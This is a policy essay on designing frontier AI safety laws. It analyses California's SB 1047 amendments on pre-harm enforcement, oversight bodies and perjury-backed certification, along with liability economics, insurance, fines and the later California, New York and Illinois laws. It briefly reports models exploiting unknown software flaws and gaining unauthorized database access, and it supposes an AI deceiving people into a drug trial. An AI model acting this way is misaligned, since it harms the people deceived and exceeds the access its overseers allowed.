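# Designing AI safety law: enforcement before harm, the placing of oversight, and safety statements under penalty of perjury

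## The three choices and the California bill that raised them

A frontier AI safety law puts safety duties on the companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. Each law sets a size or cost threshold, and a company that trains models above it is called a frontier developer. The laws are meant to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, such as from a biological weapon that a model helped someone build or a cyberattack that took down a power grid. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since September 2025.

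Anyone drafting an AI safety law has to make three choices about enforcement: whether the state may act against a developer before anyone is harmed, which public body oversees compliance, and whether a company officer must vouch for the safety work under penalty of perjury, which would make a willful lie on a material point a crime. California legislators changed all three answers in Senate Bill 1047 between July and August 2024, and the bill never became law. Its two versions are a convenient place to start because most of the underlying safety duties stayed the same while the enforcement changed.

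### What such a law contains

The text that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), has all the usual parts.

SB 1047 would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) would have become a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill used size as a proxy for danger. A company can estimate the operations before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. In its June 2024 analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth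 of the size threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models and limiting severe risks. SB 1047 called it a "safety and security protocol" and required it to describe a testing procedure and the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down. The protocol also had to state its requirements specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. Specific requirements matter because it is very hard to prove that a developer has broken a vague promise.

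Before offering a model to the public, a developer had to apply the framework by testing whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," the bill's term for catastrophic harm. The definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

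The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. An incident could be the theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does) or the failure of important safety controls.

The last part is enforcement, which involves some legal terms. The attorney general is the chief law officer of a US state and brings civil suits in its name on the public's behalf, for example against a used-car chain that winds back odometers. A civil penalty is a sum that a court or agency orders a lawbreaker to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. A factory that discharges more waste into a river than its permit allows may owe one even if the waste does no harm. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. For example, a judge may tell a builder to stop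 digging until the house next door has proper support. An oversight body is the public office that receives reports, issues guidance or checks compliance, such as the health department that inspects restaurant kitchens.

In both the factory and the kitchen, the state steps in before anyone is injured. Lawyers and lobbyists in the AI debate call this pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer for breaking a safety duty before any injury or damage occurs. Statements under penalty of perjury are ordinary too. Americans sign one every year on their federal tax returns.

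### The course of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Enforcement was somewhat ambiguous from the start. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described the attorney general's role as holding a developer accountable for severe harm or for negligence that posed an imminent threat. The summary at the top of an early text from the California Legislature referred more broadly to a civil penalty for "a violation of these provisions," without mentioning harm. The same text set up the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology.

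The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21. Two policy committees of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, then approved it, the privacy committee by 8 to 0 on June 18 and the judiciary committee by 9 to 1 on July 2 (Plural Policy, 2024). The June amendments placed the Frontier Model Division in the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. They also let the division adjust the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million floor, and added outside audits starting in 2028.

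The California Legislature's July 3 version of the bill was the strongest on all three questions. It made any failure to meet the safety duties unlawful, and from 2026 the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for a failure even if no one had been harmed. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division every year under penalty of perjury. However, a court could order a model shut down or deleted only after actual harm or when there was an imminent risk.

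On August 15 the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill 11 to 3, and Wiener announced a set of amendments. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring groups, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Three of them bear on the choices at issue:

- Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.
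- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and the Government Operations Agency took over its most important tasks.
- The certification became a "statement of compliance," sent to the attorney general, with no penalty of perjury attached.

The first change narrowed the attorney general's ability to seek civil penalties. The final text still allowed them for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk, but no longer for other violations. Short accounts sometimes overstate this change. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a tracker entry, describes it as "cutting the attorney general's ability to seek civil penalties."

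The amendments also kept or strengthened some parts of the bill. The Board of Frontier Models stayed and grew from five members to nine. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the division. Yearly independent audits, which the July text scheduled for 2028, would begin in January 2026 under the text that passed. In effect, the bill moved some of the checking from a new public office to private auditors and the reading public, while reducing what the state could do with the results. Under the new standard of conduct, developers only had to take "reasonable care," the usual test in American injury law, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk.

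Wiener said the amendments took account of concerns from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which had asked in July for a shift away from enforcement before harm occurs. Other critics were still dissatisfied. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that same day urging a veto. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the changes "more about optics than substance" and complained that they did little for universities and open-source developers.

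The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, 48 to 16. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. The milder bill drew more opposition in the Senate than the stricter version had in May. The industry campaign against it was fully under way by then, so we can't tell from the vote counts whether the campaign or something in the bill's text caused the increase.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the threshold. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted a framework based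 on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He agreed with Wiener on the need to act early: "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the view that California should leave the matter to Washington.

None of Newsom's stated objections concerned penalties before harm, the oversight body or the signed statement. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, in describing the bill, and did not criticize it. The veto is therefore poor evidence for or against the three choices. It doesn't show that the July version required too much or that the August concessions, which failed to win his signature, were pointless. Wiener replied, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of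 Senator Scott Wiener), that the veto message faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He said the veto left the companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts, and Wiener wrote the group's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

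Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers agree to chapter amendments, a follow-up law that changes a bill on terms settled at signing. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. One difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

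Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first of the three laws to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. That requirement starts in 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

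### Why the choices depend on one another

The three questions interact, so they can't be settled separately. Suppose, for example, that a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The launch is running late, so the team skips the test and releases the model, and so far nobody has been harmed.

Under the July text of SB 1047, a senior officer would have had to certify that the company had met its duties and describe the testing behind that claim. An officer who lied would have risked a perjury charge. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certification and could have alerted the attorney general, who could have sued for a penalty over a skipped test even if no harm had resulted.

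Under the text that passed, the officer would have sent an ordinary statement to the attorney general, and no specialist office would have been responsible for reading it. The yearly auditor would quite likely have caught the missing test, and the published report would have listed it unless the company could justify a redaction. But to collect a penalty, the attorney general would have needed to show that skipping the test had caused harm or amounted to an imminent risk, which is hard to show without the test that would have measured the risk. An injunction would still have been possible on California's ordinary terms, which, as Calvin notes, require a threat of irreparable injury.

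A safety duty needs someone to notice a breach, someone able to act on it, and true information for both. If a law penalizes breaches that cause no harm but nobody reads the filings, a breach will usually come to light only through an accident, and the law will in practice work only after harm. An expert office with no enforcement power behind it can discover that a developer skipped a test but can do little except publish the fact. The office and the enforcer both rely on test results held on the developer's own computers, so if signers face no penalty for false statements, a developer can mislead even the best-staffed office and escape even the largest fine.

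A drafter who loses the perjury clause can try to compensate with audits and whistleblowers, which can supply part of the reliability that a sworn statement would have given. A missing power to act is harder to replace. The nearest substitute is publicity, which works only to the extent that customers, investors or employees care about a skipped test.

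## Whether the state should be able to act before anyone is hurt

Victims' families can already sue the developer that skipped its bioweapon test if its model later helps someone kill. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes tort liability, the duty to compensate people for injuries, as America's default mechanism for governing frontier AI. A drafter is therefore deciding whether to add pre-harm enforcement to existing law, which depends on whether the prospect of a lawsuit makes developers careful enough for the state to wait until someone is hurt.

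### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out a general answer long before anyone applied it to AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability after harm with safety rules before it and found that the choice depends on four things:

- whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk
- whether a party could pay for all the harm it might do
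- whether it might do harm and never face a suit
- what each system costs to run

Liability works well when companies know more than regulators, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. When companies can't pay damages or can escape suit, rules work well because they apply regardless of a company's finances. Shavell thought the law had generally divided activities sensibly between the two, leaving most ordinary accidents to the courts and adding direct rules for serious hazards to health or the environment.

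For frontier AI, the knowledge test favors liability, though less than it first appears. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies training them. Rules can also spread only those precautions that somebody has already established, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for new ones.

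However, the same expectation can give a company a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence law as the basis for AI liability but finds it "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI, because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps with a dangerous pathogen and gets an ambiguous result. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask for the record of that test, which would not exist if the company had never run it. This is a serious drawback because everyone else depends on developers to find these risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that society urgently needs rules that apply before harm, with public bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

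AI companies also have a considerable chance of escaping suit. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI played a part. Other harms have no plausible defendant. Weil imagines a company whose openly released model helps its rivals catch up, which pushes another company to rush out something dangerous. No court would make the first company pay. Weil does expect AI harms to be easier to trace than the harm from a particular ton of greenhouse gas, which seems right for a single large disaster with many investigators.

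Cost gives little reason to prefer either liability or regulation. Shavell (2008) writes in *Liability for Accidents* that liability has an advantage because the legal system acts only after harm occurs, while regulators cost money even in years without harm. But lawsuits are expensive, with a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. The frontier industry also consists of a handful of rich companies, and one of them, Anthropic (2024), told Governor Newsom in an August 21 letter that the amended SB 1047 was likely a feasible burden for companies like itself.

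### What a company leaves out when it cannot pay

The ability to pay is where liability does worst. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it couldn't pay all the damages a court might award against it. The algebra is in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let x be the amount a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total of precautions and expected harm is lowest:

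x + p(x) · h

A company that faces only liability minimizes something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If a company with assets y causes harm h, and victims sue successfully with probability q, the company acts as though the harm were only q · min(h, y). The formula uses the smaller of h and y because victims cannot collect more than the company has. The company therefore takes too little care unless a successful suit is certain and it can pay in full.

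Suppose a model could cause $50 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $100 million would cut the chance of that from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $500 million to $50 million. This $450 million benefit to society exceeds the cost, so the company should take the precaution.

Now suppose the company has $5 billion in assets. It can't lose more than that, so the precaution cuts its own expected loss from $50 million to $5 million, a saving of $45 million. The precaution costs $100 million, so under liability alone, even careful managers who judge the odds correctly would skip it to protect the company's money.

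This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Taking the precaution would then eliminate the whole $50 million expected loss, but the precaution would still cost twice that much.

The result changes with the company's assets and its chance of escaping suit. Under strict liability, with the same harm and the same $100 million precaution:

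| Company's assets | Saving if victims are certain to win | Saving if victims have an even chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $45 million; company skips it | $22.5 million; company skips it |
| $20 billion | $180 million; company takes it | $90 million; company skips it |
| $50 billion or more | $450 million; company takes it | $225 million; company takes it |

All three companies could pay for a $500 million disaster, the damage threshold in SB 1047. Liability therefore gives reasonable incentives at the lower end of catastrophic harm, but the incentives weaken as the harm grows, when they should get stronger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) illustrates the upper end with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the chance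 of a $16 trillion harm by the same 0.9 percentage points would be worth $144 billion to society, but a company with $300 billion in assets would value it at no more than $2.7 billion.

Which companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used finances from mid-2025 to ask which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere very plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money, if the disaster didn't frighten off their investors. The financial data is old for such a fast-growing industry, and $20 billion is well below the losses from Hurricane Katrina.

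The calculation also leaves out some things that make companies careful, such as reputation and the consciences of their staff, and pressures that make them less careful. Trout and Friedman both describe a race for market share in which companies that spend money on safety have less to spend on keeping up. Trout thinks the race and other distortions matter more than the inability to pay.

Rules have their own weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. So when liability is weakened but still has some force, the best policy is to use both rules and liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would with rules alone, and liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires.

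In an exception that matters a good deal for AI, liability no longer pushes anyone above the standard if their assets or the chance of a successful suit are low enough. Precautions then depend on the rule alone. For the largest harms, the courts may be unable to make up for a light standard, though drafters often favor one because they expect the courts to do so.

### Whether insurance or larger damages could close the gap

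Suppose the law required the company with $5 billion to buy $20 billion of liability insurance, which Trout puts at about the limit of what commercial insurers will cover. The precaution would lower the insurer's expected payout by $180 million. If the insurer passed this on as a lower premium, the company would save more than the precaution's $100 million cost, so it would take the precaution. Insurance could therefore correct the company's incentive in this example, even though it would cover less than half of the harm.

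This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the company has taken the precaution. If the premium is the same either way, the precaution still saves the company only $45 million. For any harm below $20 billion, the company would then be less careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay for all of it.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can do this for most serious AI risks, citing the insurers' record with computer security. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. For AI-assisted biological attacks, insurers have no large set of past cases to estimate the odds from. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators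 would face many of the same difficulties in choosing which safeguards to require.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more hopeful about insurers but doesn't expect the market to provide this cover on its own. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and these exclusions include much of the harm that frontier safety laws address. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance company.

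Insurance cannot replace liability either, because a company that will never owe damages has little reason to insure against them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft report for California, points out that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their costs unless they are also liable.

Strict liability would help with a different problem, the difficulty of proving that a developer was careless. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, proposes it for the most powerful models, arguing that one failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. But harm on that scale could also exceed what the developer can pay, and strict liability would not change that. For ordinary injuries, the extra safety might not be worth the cost. Geistfeld (2026), in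 *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many victims already have health or other insurance, so wider liability would make the public pay twice for much of the same cover, through higher prices.

Weil would address companies' inability to pay for a catastrophe by charging them for near misses. For example, an AI system might deceive 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury might also find that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would then let each participant collect another $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss), so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

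This is clever, but the amount is probably too low. A developer pays only if its risky deployment leads to a small, visible failure, rather than to no harm or a disaster. Shavell shows that if a wrongdoer pays only a fraction q of the time, damages must be multiplied by 1/q to keep the incentive right. If one risky deployment in ten led to a successful near-miss suit, the award would have to be $20 billion instead of $2 billion, and many developers could not pay that either.

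Weil also acknowledges legal obstacles. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual loss, such as the multiple of 200 in the drug trial. The method also fails if no small accident comes before the large one.

Friedman would instead make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company can't. In the worked example, the other developers could have to pay up to $45 billion, so the precaution would be worth $405 million to them. They would have good reason to press their rival to take it, and could even afford to pay for it themselves. To do either, they would have to know that the rival was about to skip it, which would probably require audits or agreements to share test results.

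These proposals could all improve on ordinary liability, but they don't remove the need for the state to act early. Weil wants insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* also sets out this position. Under it, a developer that can't buy a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself can't deploy the model. Weil concedes that this is partly regulation. The requirement only works if the state can act against an uninsured developer before its model hurts anyone.

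### Anthropic's case for deterrence

The AI developer Anthropic made the most developed argument in the SB 1047 debate for waiting until harm occurs before enforcing the law. In a July 23, 2024 letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators moved it from broad pre-harm enforcement to what it called deterrence. Companies would decide what went into their safety frameworks. If a catastrophe then happened and a defect in a company's framework had materially contributed to it, that company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic's argument had four premises, some much stronger than others.

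Anthropic first argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. It pointed to its own framework, which was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months on it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. This description of the field in 2024 is hard to dispute. It is a good reason to keep particular test methods out of a statute, but it doesn't justify letting a company ignore a test it chose itself. The July text of SB 1047 did let developers write their own protocols, although it required those protocols to provide "reasonable assurance" and required developers to consider state guidance that didn't exist yet.

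The second premise was that the state might require the wrong things. The Frontier Model Division would have had a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, and its opinions or political agenda might have shaped what it demanded. This is a real drawback of regulation, since one office's mistake would affect every developer at once. But under Anthropic's alternative, a court would still have to decide whether a framework fell short of "best practices or relevant standards," in a field where Anthropic said best practices were unsettled. Weil defends courts by arguing that juries judge later and know more, because they can learn about the risk from how a system failed. That is a real advantage after a near miss, but the knowledge comes too late for the victims of a catastrophe.

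Anthropic also argued that developers know the most about their own technology and can adapt faster than any regulation. This is true of the engineering but less clearly true of the threats, and Anthropic itself suggested in its August letter that California draw on federal expertise in national security. Shavell extended his model to this case by supposing that only the regulator knows one of the factors that determine the harm. Companies that underestimate that factor take too little care even if they can pay for the harm, and a rule can correct them. The developers' better knowledge is therefore as good an argument for making them show their plan to someone as it is for letting them write it.

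The last premise, that liability after a catastrophe gives companies enough incentive, is the weakest. Anthropic wrote that skeptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril." In the worked example, the company bears only $5 billion of the loss, and everyone else bears the other $45 billion. The letter did not address damages larger than a developer's assets, but it said that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage these risks and offered stronger liability as the remedy. In August, Anthropic listed other possible remedies alongside liability, including regulation of insurance and private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

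Anthropic never asked for an end to all pre-harm enforcement. It wanted the state to be able to act on three grounds before any harm:

- a company's failure to develop, publish or implement a safety framework
- materially false statements about the framework
- an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety

A company that promises a bioweapon test and skips it has failed to "implement" its framework, on an ordinary reading of the word, so the attorney general could have acted on the first ground. The letter isn't entirely consistent, since it also says that the state should not "prescribe or enforce" what is in a framework. But if the detailed list is the better guide, in one respect the amended SB 1047 narrowed civil penalties more than Anthropic had asked, because they no longer applied to a company that merely failed to follow its framework.

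In other respects, the amended bill didn't go as far as Anthropic wanted. The company called the attorney general's remaining power to seek injunctions before harm "a vector for overreach." It also worried that the Government Operations Agency could bring back prescriptive standards by setting binding requirements for auditors. It still thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, but it wasn't certain.

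### Whether the time for stricter rules has come

Anthropic tied its objection to timing in its August letter, writing that prescriptive rules could make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years," once best practices were better established, as they are in aerospace and car manufacturing. The two-year mark was August 2026, and the three-year mark is August 2027.

Anthropic's position has changed. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how government should respond to rapid progress in AI. He wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, with required technical testing of frontier models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government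 should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also called for binding audits.

The 2024 letter made stricter rules depend on better knowledge of what works, whereas Amodei's essay bases the case for them on the arrival of the dangers. Dangers can arrive before anyone knows how to deal with them, so the essay does not show that the letter's condition has been met. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff found little consensus on how to make many AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and transparency. Weil objects to treating AI like nuclear power because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. The same objection applies to the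 aviation comparison.

So the condition is partly met. Developers and governments know enough for the law to require tests for some named dangers and to require companies to follow their own plans, but not enough for it to set out a complete list of safeguards that could be expected to work. An FAA for AI could begin with testing, but it would lack much of the settled engineering that aviation inspectors rely on.

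*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma." A government that acts too early may entrench policies that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law trusts companies to design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and lets public bodies check their claims. The report also says the risks have changed in the year since the law passed. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Some contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

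The dilemma is much more serious for some duties than for others. A rule that requires a particular safeguard can turn out to be wrong and be hard to remove. A duty to report incidents, or to run the tests in one's own framework, carries less of that risk, because the company can revise the framework as it learns. Delaying a reporting duty also means losing information. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if regulators hadn't assumed insurers would gather the data, the United States could have required companies to report cyber incidents twenty years earlier and would now know far more about which defenses work.

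On this evidence, the state should be able to act before harm occurs when a developer breaks its own framework, lies about it or creates an imminent danger, but should be more cautious about dictating which safeguards developers use. Even the narrowest of these duties needs a penalty for breaking it. In the worked example, the company is $55 million better off if it skips the precaution, so a fine will change its decision only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds $55 million.

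## Setting fines for breaches that have hurt no one

A fine for breaking a safety duty can work where damages fail, because it can be much smaller than the harm. The company in the worked example gains $55 million by skipping its precaution. If the state has an even chance of discovering the breach and collecting the fine, any fine above $110 million makes skipping the precaution unprofitable on average. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $550 million. A company with $5 billion in assets can pay either sum, although it could not pay for a $50 billion disaster.

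In general, a fine F deters a breach that is worth g to the company when

q · F > g

where q is the chance that the company ends up paying. A drafter influences both F and q. The statute puts a cap on F. The trigger, which is the condition the attorney general must prove before a court can award the fine, affects q, because a breach that the state discovers but can't prove in court costs the company very little.

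### What the attorney general has to prove

The widest trigger for a fine is a breach of any duty in the act. The attorney general would only have to show, for example, that the law required a test and the developer didn't run it, not how dangerous the model was. This is simple when the duty is specific, but under a standard such as "reasonable assurance," the two sides would argue about whether the developer's tests were good enough, as Anthropic feared in July 2024. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, complained in an August 2 letter to Wiener that AI safety had no standard benchmarks, so developers and auditors would both struggle to measure compliance.

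A trigger this wide also catches trivial breaches. The July text of SB 1047 required developers to publish a uniform price schedule for access to their models. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of the bill's successive versions, a developer that forgot to publish this schedule would have faced the same maximum fine as one that released a model without testing it. The clause did not require judges to treat the two breaches differently, though they surely would have.

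At the narrower end, the law could penalize only failures to publish or to be honest. Anthropic's July letter summarized its proposal this way. The state can prove such failures easily, because officials can check whether a required document is on the company's website and never have to decide which safeguards work. But as Anthropic conceded in August, transparency alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval." If a company promises a bioweapon test that it intends to run, then skips it and says nothing more, it may not even have made a false statement.

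The obvious fix is to add a company's failure to follow its own framework as a third ground for fines, which Anthropic also accepted. The state can then fine the company for skipping a test without having chosen the test. But a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring frameworks to be specific, but Anthropic thought it impractical to describe every test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last several months.

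A sensible compromise would let developers change their frameworks as they learn, as long as they publish each change before relying on it. Neither the final SB 1047 nor SB 53 requires this. Both give a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version, so a developer could delete a test, launch the model the same day and tell the public a month later. Under SB 1047, the weakened framework would still have had to meet the standard of reasonable care. A drafter who relies on companies' own promises should make a weaker promise take effect only when it is published.

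A third possibility is to fine only breaches that create an imminent risk. This spares companies from suits over paperwork, and the state doesn't have to wait for victims. However, the attorney general has to prove the danger, often without the test results that would have shown it. Fines are also too slow for imminent dangers. If a model is about to help somebody carry out an attack, the state needs to get it withdrawn within days, long before a lawsuit would end in a fine.

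The narrowest rule is to fine a company only when its breach causes actual harm. This leaves companies free to experiment and avoids arguments about disasters that might never have happened. But for the largest disasters, the fine adds almost nothing to liability, because damages would already have taken everything the company owns. It adds a little for harms that the company can pay for. If skipping a test leaves a 1 percent chance of such a harm, a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000.

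The attorney general must also show that the breach caused the harm. The company can reply that the test it skipped would have found nothing, or that the results would not have changed its decision to launch. Either claim is hard to refute without the test results.

### How the penalty clause in SB 1047 changed

The August amendments didn't change the size of the fines. For a first violation, a court could impose a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later violation, up to 30 percent. That cost was based on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so salaries and most other research costs didn't count.

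The legislature changed what triggers a fine by moving a condition over from injunctions. The July text listed death, bodily harm, harm to property, theft and "an imminent risk or threat to public safety" as conditions for an injunction, but let a court award a fine without any of them. The August text, in section 22606(a)(1), made nearly the same list a condition for a fine and removed it from injunctions.

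| | July 3, 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | The same |
| Condition for a fine | Any violation | A violation that causes harm or theft, or constitutes an imminent risk |
| Condition for an injunction under the bill | A model that has caused harm or theft, or constitutes an imminent risk | None stated |

The move also made the wording stricter. Under the July list, it was enough that the model had caused harm. Because the August list described the violation instead, the attorney general would have faced the problem of proving that the broken duty, as well as the model, had caused the injury.

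In other respects the new trigger was broader than it sounds. The clause set no minimum level of harm, so one injured person or some damaged property would have been enough. It also included theft without specifying whose property. On a literal reading, a developer whose poor security let someone steal its model's weights could have owed a fine even if nobody outside the company had lost anything. That would have been useful, since stolen weights are dangerous well before anyone uses them, but it isn't clear that the legislature intended it.

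The amended bill also kept some smaller fines that did not require harm. Under the text the California Legislature passed, operators of large computing clusters could owe up to $50,000 for a first failure to check on customers and up to $100,000 for later ones. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the auditing rules could also owe fines, up to a limit of $10 million for related violations. So when nobody had been harmed, the state could have fined an auditor for recklessly checking a developer's testing, but it could have fined the developer for skipping the test only if it proved an imminent risk.

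This part of the clause has a drafting mistake that anyone borrowing from it should correct. It refers to auditors who violate paragraph (6) of the audit rules, but that paragraph contains the developer's duty to publish the audit report. The ban on misrepresentation by auditors is in paragraph (7). The $50,000 limit also refers only to first violations of the rules for computing clusters, so the limit for an auditor's first violation is unclear.

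People on both sides described the earlier trigger wrongly while the bill was still under consideration. On July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a startup investor, that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs." Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred."

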